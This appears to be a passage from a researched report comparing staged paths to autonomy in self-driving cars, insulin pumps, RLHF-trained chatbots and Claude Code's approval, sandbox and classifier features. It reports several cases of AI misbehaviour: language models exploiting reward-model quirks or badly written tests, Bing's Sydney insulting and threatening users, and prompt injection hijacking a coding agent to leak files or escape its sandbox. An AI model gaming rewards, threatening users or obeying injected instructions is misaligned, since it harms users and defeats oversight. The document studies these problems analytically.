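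Waymo has adopted a similar account in its marketing. Its 2020 post *10 Innovations That Make Driving Safer, and What Comes Next* puts fully autonomous vehicles tenth in a list that includes anti-lock brakes, emergency braking and lane-keeping. But the list also includes headrests and crash test dummies, which contributed nothing to self-driving, so a technology's inclusion doesn't show that self-driving developed from it.

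Without the industry's safety work, Waymo could probably have paid to develop its own computer-controlled brakes and steering, since Becker estimates that it was spending close to a billion dollars a year by 2020. Making them as reliable as carmakers' parts would have been harder, because those had already been tested in millions of cars. The lidar, maps and driving software would have come from robotics either way. It seems more likely that Waymo would have been delayed by some years than that it would never have existed.

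Waymo shows that a company doesn't have to sell driver assistance first, but not that skipping this stage is better for everyone. Few companies have a parent like Google to fund them while they have little to sell. Tesla's gradual path has also led to rides with no one at the wheel, so Urmson's comparison with jumping was too strong. But the assistance stage doesn't seem to have made Tesla faster. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public seven years after abandoning AutoPilot, while Tesla took more than ten years to get from Autosteer to its first rides without a safety monitor.

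## Insulin pumps: from automatic shut-off to automatic dosing

Unlike Waymo, which skipped the assistance stage, the developers of automatic insulin pumps planned one from the start. Their first product would only stop a pump from giving insulin, and later ones would calculate the dose.

### Too much insulin and too little

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). Patients have to take insulin for life, by injection or from a small pump that delivers it under the skin. Too much insulin can make them pass out or die within hours, while too little damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart over many years. Taking none is dangerous much sooner because it causes ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood.

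A large American trial found that tight glucose control reduced long-term complications by 35–76%, but it also keeps glucose closer to dangerously low levels. According to a history of automatic pumps by Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes charity formerly called JDRF, even patients who met one of the recommended targets spent almost 12 hours a day with high glucose and 80 minutes with dangerously low glucose.

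### Four control rules

Each kind of device follows a different rule. Glucose levels here are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the usual target range is 70 to 180.

1. Alarm: a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes and sounds an alarm below a set limit. The patient has to wake up and act.
2. Threshold shut-off: when glucose reaches the limit, the pump stops for up to two hours unless the patient restarts it. It then returns to its normal rate.
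3. Predictive shut-off: the pump stops before glucose gets that low.
4. Hybrid closed loop: the pump also raises the dose when glucose is high. It is a hybrid because patients still tell the pump when to give insulin for meals.

*Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of low glucose in children, gives the predictive rule for one pump, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G. It stops when glucose is no more than 70 mg/dL above the patient's low limit and the pump predicts that it will be within about 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes. A simple prediction would be

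predicted glucose = present glucose + change per minute × 30

If the limit is 60 and glucose is at 110 and falling by 2 a minute, the prediction is 50, so the pump stops.

A closed loop uses the same negative feedback as Sperry's aircraft stabilizer. In its simplest form,

insulin rate = preset rate + *k* × (glucose − target)

With a preset rate of 1 unit an hour, a target of 120 and a *k* of 0.01, the pump gives 1.6 units an hour when glucose is 180 and 0.4 when it is 60. Real systems also have to allow for insulin still active from earlier doses. *Coming of age* (Thabit and Hovorka, 2016) reports that a patient's daily need for insulin can vary from one third of the usual amount to three times the usual amount. Automatic shut-off helps on days when the need is low, but not when it is high.

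### Why adding insulin is more dangerous than stopping it

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and a pump giving one unit an hour holds it steady at 110. If a faulty sensor reading stops the pump for two hours, the patient misses two units and glucose rises toward 210, which is too high but not an emergency. If a faulty reading instead makes the pump give two extra units, the pump can't remove them, and glucose falls toward 10, which is low enough to kill.

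*Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* also describes low glucose, caused largely by too much insulin or by exercise, as the greatest short-term risk, and high glucose as mainly a longer-term risk.

Sensor errors matter far more once a pump can add insulin. In guidance to manufacturers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that sensors sometimes show glucose rising when it is falling, and that feeding such an error into an automatic system could be life-threatening.

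### JDRF's roadmap

Automatic dosing is older than automatic shut-off. In 1974 a German doctor, Ernst Pfeiffer, developed a machine that measured glucose and delivered insulin by itself, but it was the size of a refrigerator and only hospitals could use it. JDRF started a project to build a wearable version in 2005. That December, JDRF and the US National Institutes of Health held a workshop called *Obstacles and Opportunities on the Road to an Artificial Pancreas*. Al Mann, founder of the pump maker MiniMed, told the meeting that such systems would kill people.

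Aaron Kowalski, the JDRF scientist who led the project, published a roadmap in 2009. *New technologies for diabetes* lists its six steps.

| Step | What the pump does by itself | What the patient still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops when glucose is low and the patient doesn't respond | Sets all doses |
| 2 | Gives less insulin when it predicts a low | Sets all doses |
| 3 | Also gives more when it predicts a high | Sets the basic rate and meal doses |
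| 4 | Adjusts insulin throughout the day | Requests meal doses |
| 5 | Handles meals as well | Looks after the equipment |
| 6 | Also gives other hormones, such as one that raises glucose | Looks after the equipment |

Kowalski put shut-off first because it was easier to develop and would help with regulators' fears about faulty sensors. The longer plan was public. diaTribe, a diabetes publication, called shut-off "a safety feature" and reported in the next sentence that Kowalski considered it the first step toward "closing the loop". Today's Medical Developments (2013) also described a successful trial of shut-off as a step toward Medtronic's goal of a fully automated artificial pancreas.

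Researchers learned how to automate dosing without relying on shut-off pumps. In 2007 a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported on a system that adjusted insulin every five minutes. In 2008 doctors at Yale published a trial of automatic dosing in 17 adolescents. Medtronic's first shut-off pump did not go on sale in Europe until 2009. The early steps gave companies something to sell while they worked toward a harder product. Medtronic already dominated the pump market and, according to JDRF's leaders, saw little reason to hurry.

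Companies didn't strictly follow the steps in order either. Medtronic introduced predictive shut-off in Europe in 2015, and its American rival Tandem released a pump with the same feature in 2018, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. By then, a hybrid closed loop had been on the American market for more than a year.

### Separate rules for stopping and dosing

When JDRF first asked the FDA about testing automatic systems in people, officials suggested testing them in mice. Researchers in Virginia and Italy instead built a computer simulation of 300 patients with different metabolisms, and in 2008 the agency accepted the simulation as a substitute for animal tests. One JDRF scientist estimated that this saved at least five years.

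FDA's *Draft Guidance for Industry and Food and Drug Administration Staff* (2011) covered only pumps that stop or reduce insulin. A company whose pump used a simple on/off threshold might be able to skip the hospital pilot study and start with a trial in patients' homes, if it supplied enough safety information. Pumps that shut off based on a prediction needed the pilot study, because a prediction can go wrong in more ways than a threshold.

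JDRF thought this was far too cautious, since patients in more than 40 countries were already using shut-off pumps. It collected over 120,000 signatures on a petition and bought full-page newspaper advertisements. FDA moved the work to a different team and in November 2012 published final guidance that also covered automatic dosing. Under this guidance, trials would start in hospital, continue in places such as hotels and diabetes camps, and finish at home, with less supervision at each stage. The agency wrote that it expected the technology to develop incrementally.

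The FDA then pushed the industry to move faster. Its staff met with Medtronic every month from 2013. Medtronic had not planned to sell a closed-loop system until 2019, but the FDA approved its MiniMed 670G in September 2016.

Insulin pumps followed all three routes to autonomy. The 670G reused predictive shut-off and added automatic dosing, as *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* describes. Shut-off substituted for a patient who slept through an alarm, and automatic dosing later took over many of the decisions patients made while awake. The permission route is the hardest to establish. Starting with shut-off probably made automatic dosing easier for the FDA to accept, but the campaign, the simulation and better sensors may have mattered more.

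Patients would likely have got automatic dosing even without the shut-off stage. In 2014 Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and two collaborators built their own closed loop from existing devices and published the design. The FDA could not stop them because they were distributing only ideas. An approved pump might have arrived a few years later, but a much longer delay seems unlikely.

### What the trials measured

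*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports the main trial of threshold shut-off, ASPIRE In-Home, which Medtronic funded. The three-month trial enrolled 247 people aged 16 to 70 who often had low glucose at night. Researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to a pump with shut-off and 126 to a pump and sensor without it.

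The main outcome combined how far glucose fell below 65 mg/dL with how long it stayed there. A low of 30 minutes at 10 mg/dL below that cut-off counts as 300. The average night-time low scored 980 with shut-off, 37.5% less than the 1,568 without it. Patients with shut-off also had fewer lows, 1.5 a week instead of 2.2.

The other question was whether stopping insulin did harm. Bergenstal and his colleagues analysed 1,438 night-time pump stops that lasted the full two hours. Glucose averaged 93 at the end of the stop and 169 two hours later. By then it was above 200 in about a quarter of cases, but nobody developed ketoacidosis. Results from a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months barely differed between the groups.

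Four patients, all in the group without shut-off, had a severe low, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if shut-off had no effect, all four would be in that group by chance about one time in 15.

Before ASPIRE's results appeared, the FDA had also pointed out a flaw in trials of this kind, in which the same sensor controls the pump and measures the outcome. The pump can react only to the lows its sensor detects, so recorded lows may fall by more than real ones.

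The study behind the 670G's approval was less rigorous in that it had no control group. It followed 123 adolescents and adults for three months and compared their results with their own earlier ones. Time with low glucose fell by 44% and time with high glucose by 11%. People in a trial often look after themselves better than usual, so the pump may not account for all of the improvement.

A 2019 trial of Tandem's Control-IQ system dealt with that problem. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, 168 people aged 14 or over were randomly assigned to use either the closed loop or an ordinary pump and sensor for six months. Time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop, an increase of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% without it. Time with low glucose also fell with the closed loop.

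Later evidence mostly agrees:

- *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomized trials in 2025 and found a gain of 11.75 percentage points in time in range. Lows during the day did not clearly decrease.
- *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* followed more than 9,000 users, whose time in range also rose by over 10 points. They kept automatic dosing on for a median of 94% of the time. This answers a doubt that Kowalski (2015), in *Pathway to Artificial Pancreas Systems Revisited*, had raised about whether patients would adopt it, though the analysis included only people who wore their sensors regularly.
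- *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents*, a 2026 review, found more time in range, generally without more low glucose. In one of its trials, 3 of 112 young people using an automatic system had a severe low, compared with 1 of 53 receiving standard care. Those numbers are too small to show a difference in either direction.

### Recalls

Automatic dosing has brought the kind of fault that Mann and FDA worried about. One defect in Tandem's software made pumps misread glucose trends after losing contact with the sensor, so they could give too much or too little insulin. ItsRecalled, a site that republishes recall notices, lists the recall as Class I, FDA's most serious category. Another defect could trigger an unexpected automatic dose, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*.

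But the largest numbers of reported injuries come from pumps that stopped delivering insulin. A fault that halts insulin delivery in Tandem's t:slim X2 led to 700 confirmed adverse events and 59 reported injuries, according to a notice the FDA posted. In November 2026 Tandem recalled some of its smaller Mobi pumps because they falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

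Stopping insulin is still safer than adding it, but only if the stop is short, so a safe stop needs a time limit or someone who will notice it. A threshold shut-off pump starts again after two hours even if the patient sleeps the whole time. The Mobi stayed off until its user acknowledged the alarm, and the false alarms could recur.

The injury counts can't show the pumps' risk per day of use because they don't include how many days patients wore the pumps. They also don't show how many injuries the same patients would have had while dosing by hand.

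### Why the accounts are clearer than for cars

The trials provide better evidence on that last question than anything available for Autopilot. The Control-IQ trial had a randomly assigned control group with a similar pump and sensor, so the main difference between the groups was the automation. By contrast, NHTSA's disputed 40% figure for Autosteer came from a before-and-after comparison.

Total harm is also easier to work out for pumps than for cars, because exposure hardly changes. A patient needs insulin 24 hours a day with or without an automatic pump, whereas a driver may drive further in a more relaxing car. Patients might still respond to a safer pump by eating more freely or checking their glucose less often. But the sensor records how those changes affect their glucose, so the results of a six-month trial include much of that response.

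The person who bears the risk of a wrong dose is also the one whose eyes and kidneys stand to benefit. Pedestrians hit by a partly automated car get no such trade. (For young children, the parents have to decide.)

Glucose is a useful outcome because sensors record each patient's level every few minutes, while most drivers go years without a crash. But it is only a stand-in for the harms that matter most, which are long-term complications and severe lows. The long-term benefit depends on earlier evidence that tighter control prevents complications, and severe lows are too rare for trials of this size to measure reliably. ASPIRE's control group had 0.13 severe lows per patient per year. A three-month trial would need roughly 3,000 people, about twelve times as many as ASPIRE had, to reliably detect a halving of that rate. FDA recognized this problem in 2011 and agreed to consider sensor readings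 instead.

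## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and ChatGPT

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides a signal it otherwise lacks for whether its answers are helpful or harmful, comparable to the glucose reading an insulin pump uses to adjust its dose. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions.

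Researchers concerned about AI safety did much of the early work on RLHF. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, and people who share those concerns disagree about whether RLHF did more to make AI safe or to speed up AI development.

### Goals that are hard to write down

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. In a video game the reward can be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of training a robot to scramble an egg. If an engineer rewarded the robot for keeping the egg moving, it might learn to fling the egg around the kitchen.

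"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" linked the difficulty of specifying a precise reward to a wider worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that don't match human values. It described communicating what people actually want as "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". It also gave a practical motive, since reinforcement learning could do far more if it didn't need a precise reward. The dual effect was visible from the start, because a system that does what people want is both safer and more useful.

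In the experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. The program learned a reward from these choices while it practised. Between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks, and people judged less than 1% of what the program did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had an obvious reward formula.

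Paul Christiano later explained that he had wanted to show this because most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He expected simple RLHF to fail on tasks people can't judge well, but thought nobody would work on fixing it until the simple version existed. A team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019.

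### How the training works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, its large language model from 2020. They called the result InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
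2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, *r*.
3. The language model wrote answers to new requests, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's error, or loss, is

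loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chooses A and 1.31 if the contractor chooses B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, so an unexpected choice changes them more than an expected one.

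| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer | Loss if people prefer it | Loss if they prefer the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Only the gaps between scores matter, as with chess ratings, since adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe similar work at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They report that a gap of 1 is equivalent to about 174 points on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players. They also checked the predicted probabilities against people's choices. The probabilities were very accurate for reward models trained only to judge helpfulness, and slightly underconfident for those that also judged harmlessness.

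In the third step, the language model doesn't simply chase the highest score. It is rewarded for

*r*(answer) − *β* × log(new probability of the answer ÷ starting probability)

The second part is a penalty for drifting from the model produced by the first step, and *β* sets how strong it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *β* is 0.1. A good, ordinary answer scores 1.5, and training has made it 20 times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.3, which leaves 1.2. A strange answer that the reward model overrates scores 2.5, but training would have to make it a million times as likely. That penalty is 1.4, which leaves 1.1, less than the ordinary answer's total.

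The penalty is necessary because a reward model only imitates human judgement. In one test by Bai and colleagues, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The reward models scored a fluent answer with several errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. In another experiment, they trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, then used one to train a language model and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave increasingly high scores that the second did not match, a sign that the language model was exploiting the first model's quirks.

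RLHF also substitutes a model for human evaluators. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 requests, and the reward model could then score any number of further answers without the contractors. Christiano and colleagues had presented the reduction in human effort as a main advantage of the method.

### InstructGPT and the 100-times-larger model

OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 received examples of how to follow instructions beforehand. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

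Safety improved less evenly. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no fewer without that request. When asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to prioritize helpfulness during training, even for potentially harmful requests. They described the models' obedience to harmful instructions as perhaps their greatest limitation.

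InstructGPT was therefore safer mainly in the sense that it did what the user asked. Following instructions more reliably helps prevent accidents but does little to prevent misuse. More autonomous systems also need this reliability, because a program that often misreads its instructions can't work unattended for long.

The training also needed little computing power. The main InstructGPT run used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of GPT-3's 3,640. Ouyang and colleagues, a safety team, concluded that for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment (work to make models follow people's intentions) was more cost-effective than training larger models. They were clearly describing a capability externality, an increase in what AI can do that results from work meant to make it safer.

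The researchers had a good reason to want such a result. A loss of ability caused by safety training is called an "alignment tax", and companies may skip a technique if the loss is large. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into its training reversed most of the losses. A safety technique protects no one unless it is adopted, so it's hard to blame researchers for making theirs commercially attractive, though doing so also speeds up deployment.

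### A cost for small models, a gain for large ones

Anthropic's researchers, some of whom had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, measured the alignment tax in models of seven sizes. Their contractors held ordinary conversations with the models and picked the more helpful of two answers. In separate conversations, the contractors tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer.

Small models got worse at standard language tests after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better at questions given without worked examples, and did about as well as before when examples were included. RLHF also made models that had already trained on code better at programming. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a large model without RLHF. They cautioned that nearly all the comparisons involved answers from the largest models and may have been poorly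 suited to the small ones.

RLHF improved the large models' results when they had to work out what kind of answer was needed, but not when examples made that clear. If it had taught them new facts or skills, one would expect improvement in both kinds of test. RLHF probably made their existing abilities easier to use, at least in these tests.

Bai and colleagues raised the same question about RLHF generally, though they called it "perhaps ill-defined". They noticed that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's drift from its starting point:

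gain in reward ∝ √drift

Drift here is the average of the logarithm in the penalty above. Doubling the gain in reward requires four times as much drift. Small adjustments would be expected to produce this pattern, because a change of size *d* raises the reward in proportion to *d* but increases the drift in proportion to *d*². Picking the best of several answers from the model before this training produces similar behaviour. They tentatively suggested that, as long as the pattern holds, training may only be selecting from what the model already does.

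Training for harmlessness could also make a model less useful. Some early versions told people to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The contractors had picked the worse answer in the conversations used for harmlessness training, so the data showed what to avoid but included few examples of a thoughtful reply. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help.

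### ChatGPT and the $10 billion dispute

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published that month, Christiano (2023) defended his work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. The main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong.

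Habryka argued that RLHF was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano thought this confused a technique with a product. ChatGPT was built for conversation and easy for the public to try, and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

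| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | RLHF | Chat format, easy access and better underlying models |
| Could supervised training have replaced RLHF? | Not adequately | Nearly |
| Would others have developed RLHF? | Perhaps much later | Yes, once it mattered commercially |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |

The $10 billion figure was the smaller part of the disagreement. Christiano at first called it unreasonable. Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, including inside large companies, and estimated the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano replied that he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was several times too high, in which case $10 billion would be a much larger share of it.

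The remaining questions were how much harm the money did and how much of it to attribute to RLHF. Habryka thought investment drawn in by ChatGPT would go disproportionately to companies trying to build human-level AI, so he counted each dollar as three to five dollars of ordinary investment. He also worried about the number of companies joining the race. Both men made clear that their estimates in weeks were guesses, and those estimates cover the whole release of ChatGPT. Christiano's guess for his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 was only a few days.

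He also doubted that withholding RLHF would have been wise even if it had delayed AI. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly, leaving less time to study systems close to the dangerous ones. He compared the idea to opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes would stay unpopular. The comparison is a little unfair to his critics, because a few months of delay could be valuable if safety researchers used them well. But their position does have a weakness, because making AI less useful does not necessarily make it safe.

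### Comparing models trained with and without RLHF

As evidence that the effect was small, Christiano cited a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used RLHF only for the later model, and he had seen head-to-head tests that showed "real but modest effects".

This comparison gives some evidence about the value of the reinforcement-learning step, but little about the value of asking people what they prefer. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that people rated highest, so human feedback had already shaped it and only the reinforcement learning was missing. The later model may also have differed in other ways, such as its original training text, which would weaken the comparison further.

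InstructGPT provides a cleaner test because Ouyang and colleagues built both of the models they compared from the same GPT-3. Contractors preferred the full InstructGPT model to one trained only on human-written answers about 73% of the time, which happens to equal a score gap of 1. The supervised model was still clearly better than plain GPT-3. Saying that supervised training works "nearly as well" is somewhat generous, but Habryka's view that RLHF was nearly the only thing that mattered is less consistent with this evidence.

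Average preferences may not reflect what matters most to a company, though. One commenter guessed that the two methods differ modestly in how often they produce good answers and more in how often they produce terrible ones. Suppose one chatbot says something outrageous in 1 of 1,000 conversations and another in 1 of 100,000. Contractors comparing a few hundred ordinary answers would hardly notice the difference. But at a million conversations a day, the first chatbot would cause 1,000 incidents and the second 10.

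Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to confirm this in February 2023, a few weeks after the debate began. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that the episode supported his side because the next-best method had produced an "economically unviable" chatbot, and he predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

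The case for this depends on Gwern's guess, and even if the guess is right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It used an early version of a newer model, GPT-4, and it could search the web, where people planted text for it to find. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself heavily, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, though neither used RLHF. That suggests Microsoft did its supervised training poorly, not that supervised training is inadequate. Microsoft's first remedy was to limit the length of conversations, which required no new training method.

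Sydney shows that adding a chat window to a strong model was not enough to make a dependable product. This partly supports Habryka's view that avoiding bad answers was important, but it doesn't show whether that required RLHF in particular or just careful training of some kind.

### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's work. Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* introduces Schulman as the leader of ChatGPT's creation and an author of PPO, the algorithm in InstructGPT's third step. Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning who had moved to language models, so he was clearly well placed to combine the two. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him it would speed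 up commercial AI.

Habryka wanted to see the method appear at a company with no connection to Christiano's circle, and on this point the evidence supports him. Anthropic used RLHF early, but former OpenAI staff founded it. DeepMind had used human feedback by 2022 in a system called GopherCite, but Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's first team for RLHF on language models, had moved to DeepMind in 2019. No unconnected company produced a rival trained with RLHF in the nearly two and a half years between OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 and releasing ChatGPT.

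Google, however, had LaMDA, which Bai and colleagues describe as a system trained for helpful, factual and safe conversation by supervised methods, using people's ratings of single answers. A chatbot could evidently be built without RLHF. Google was apparently unwilling to release LaMDA until ChatGPT's success changed that.

Habryka also noticed that some safety researchers defended RLHF inconsistently. They told him that it would have happened anyway, so it did no harm, but also that their work on it was important because it might not have happened otherwise. Christiano answered that starting in 2017 gave safety researchers years to work on the next problems, while companies would have adopted RLHF only when their models became good enough to sell. An early start could therefore help safety without bringing products forward much.

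That answer is coherent, but Christiano himself raised the best objection to it. Most of the follow-up methods did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected some of them to show interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. In hindsight, researchers might have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale.

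Christiano thought a stronger argument against the safety community was that its members had helped to train large language models. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has said that OpenAI made its models larger because the existing ones weren't capable enough for RLHF. If so, the desire to test a safety method contributed to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and those models may have accelerated AI more than the method did. OpenAI also had many other reasons to build larger models, including money from Microsoft.

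A reasonable guess is that without the early safety work, some company would have released a popular chatbot between several months and two years later than ChatGPT. The company would still have needed people's judgements of good and bad answers in some form, though not necessarily reinforcement learning. The chatbot might have behaved worse at first, and Microsoft's experience with Sydney suggests that public embarrassment would have put the company under strong pressure to improve it.

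### Training on answers that a program can check

Later developments partly supported Christiano's view that RLHF was replaceable. Many developers dropped the separate reward model and PPO. The French company Mistral, for example, trained the chat version of its 2023 model Mixtral 8x7B with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers still needed people's comparisons to train models this way, but they no longer needed reinforcement learning.

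From late 2024, developers also began to use reinforcement learning heavily on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The reward can simply be 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. People don't have to compare answers, and a confident tone is less likely to get a wrong answer rewarded, although a model can still exploit badly written tests.

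The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to combine the two kinds of training when it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained R1 to imitate some worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A later round mixed those problems with general requests, for which reward models scored the responses on helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers have used many variations of this method in 2025 and 2026. Preference training still shapes how a model talks and what it refuses, while training on checkable tasks produces much of the improvement in reasoning and coding.

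RLHF made this shift easier because companies already had software and staff for applying reinforcement learning to language models. But RLHF was probably not essential. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on checkable problems alone, with no human preferences and no worked examples. It reasoned well, though its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. The idea of rewarding a program for verified success is also much older than RLHF.

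Whether the newer training adds ability or draws out what is already there is disputed, much as it was for RLHF. A common test gives a model many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts before training and 40% afterward. Given 200 attempts, the untrained model would have a 98% chance of solving it at least once. Training therefore made the model more likely to produce a solution it could already find.

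Researchers at Tsinghua University found this pattern in 2025 across several mathematics and coding tests. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as attempts increased, which suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions they tried. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on more varied problems and reported the opposite for some tasks, including ones that the original model never solved however often it tried. Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so their results are a poor guide to what the largest training runs now achieve.

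Much of the improvement also seems to come from models learning to use longer reasoning well before they answer, with a smaller gain when the length stays fixed. This kind of improvement is hard to classify, because a student who learns to check each line of a proof has gained something even without learning any new mathematics.

The distinction may matter less for autonomy than it appears. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 0.5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 60% of the time. Training that only made existing skills more reliable could therefore turn a model that needs a person to check every step into one that can often work alone.

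## Coding agents: from approval prompts to automatic approval

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could originally read files and run a few harmless commands freely, but it needed the user's approval to change a file or run almost anything else. Users could have to give hundreds of approvals a day. Anthropic has since replaced most of these approvals with two safety features: a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, and a classifier, which allows or blocks each action.

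### Approval fatigue

A prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox in October 2025, warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Drivers who supervise a steering system for weeks also become less attentive.

Anthropic later reported that users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. A more informative figure is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They evidently do object when they have something worth reading, although a plan is also easier to disagree with than a line of code.

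### A sandbox around the commands

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the folder where the user is working and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts. If Claude needs something outside these limits, the user gets a notice and can allow it.

The sandbox's limits on file access and network access depend on each other. The main danger is prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack the agent. With an open network connection, a hijacked agent could send private files to an attacker. With free access to the computer's files, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

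In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts concern actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, which may make them more worth reading. Anthropic describes the reduction as safe, but the figure measures convenience, not how often something went wrong.

Unlike an approval prompt, a sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention. But it is inconvenient, because much programming involves connecting to other machines, and every exception needs configuring.

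Before Anthropic introduced its sandbox, OpenAI had already used confinement to reduce approval prompts in its rival agent, Codex. The command-line version, released in April 2025, had a "full auto" mode that ran commands without asking for approval, but only inside the current folder and with no network access.

### What the classifier checks

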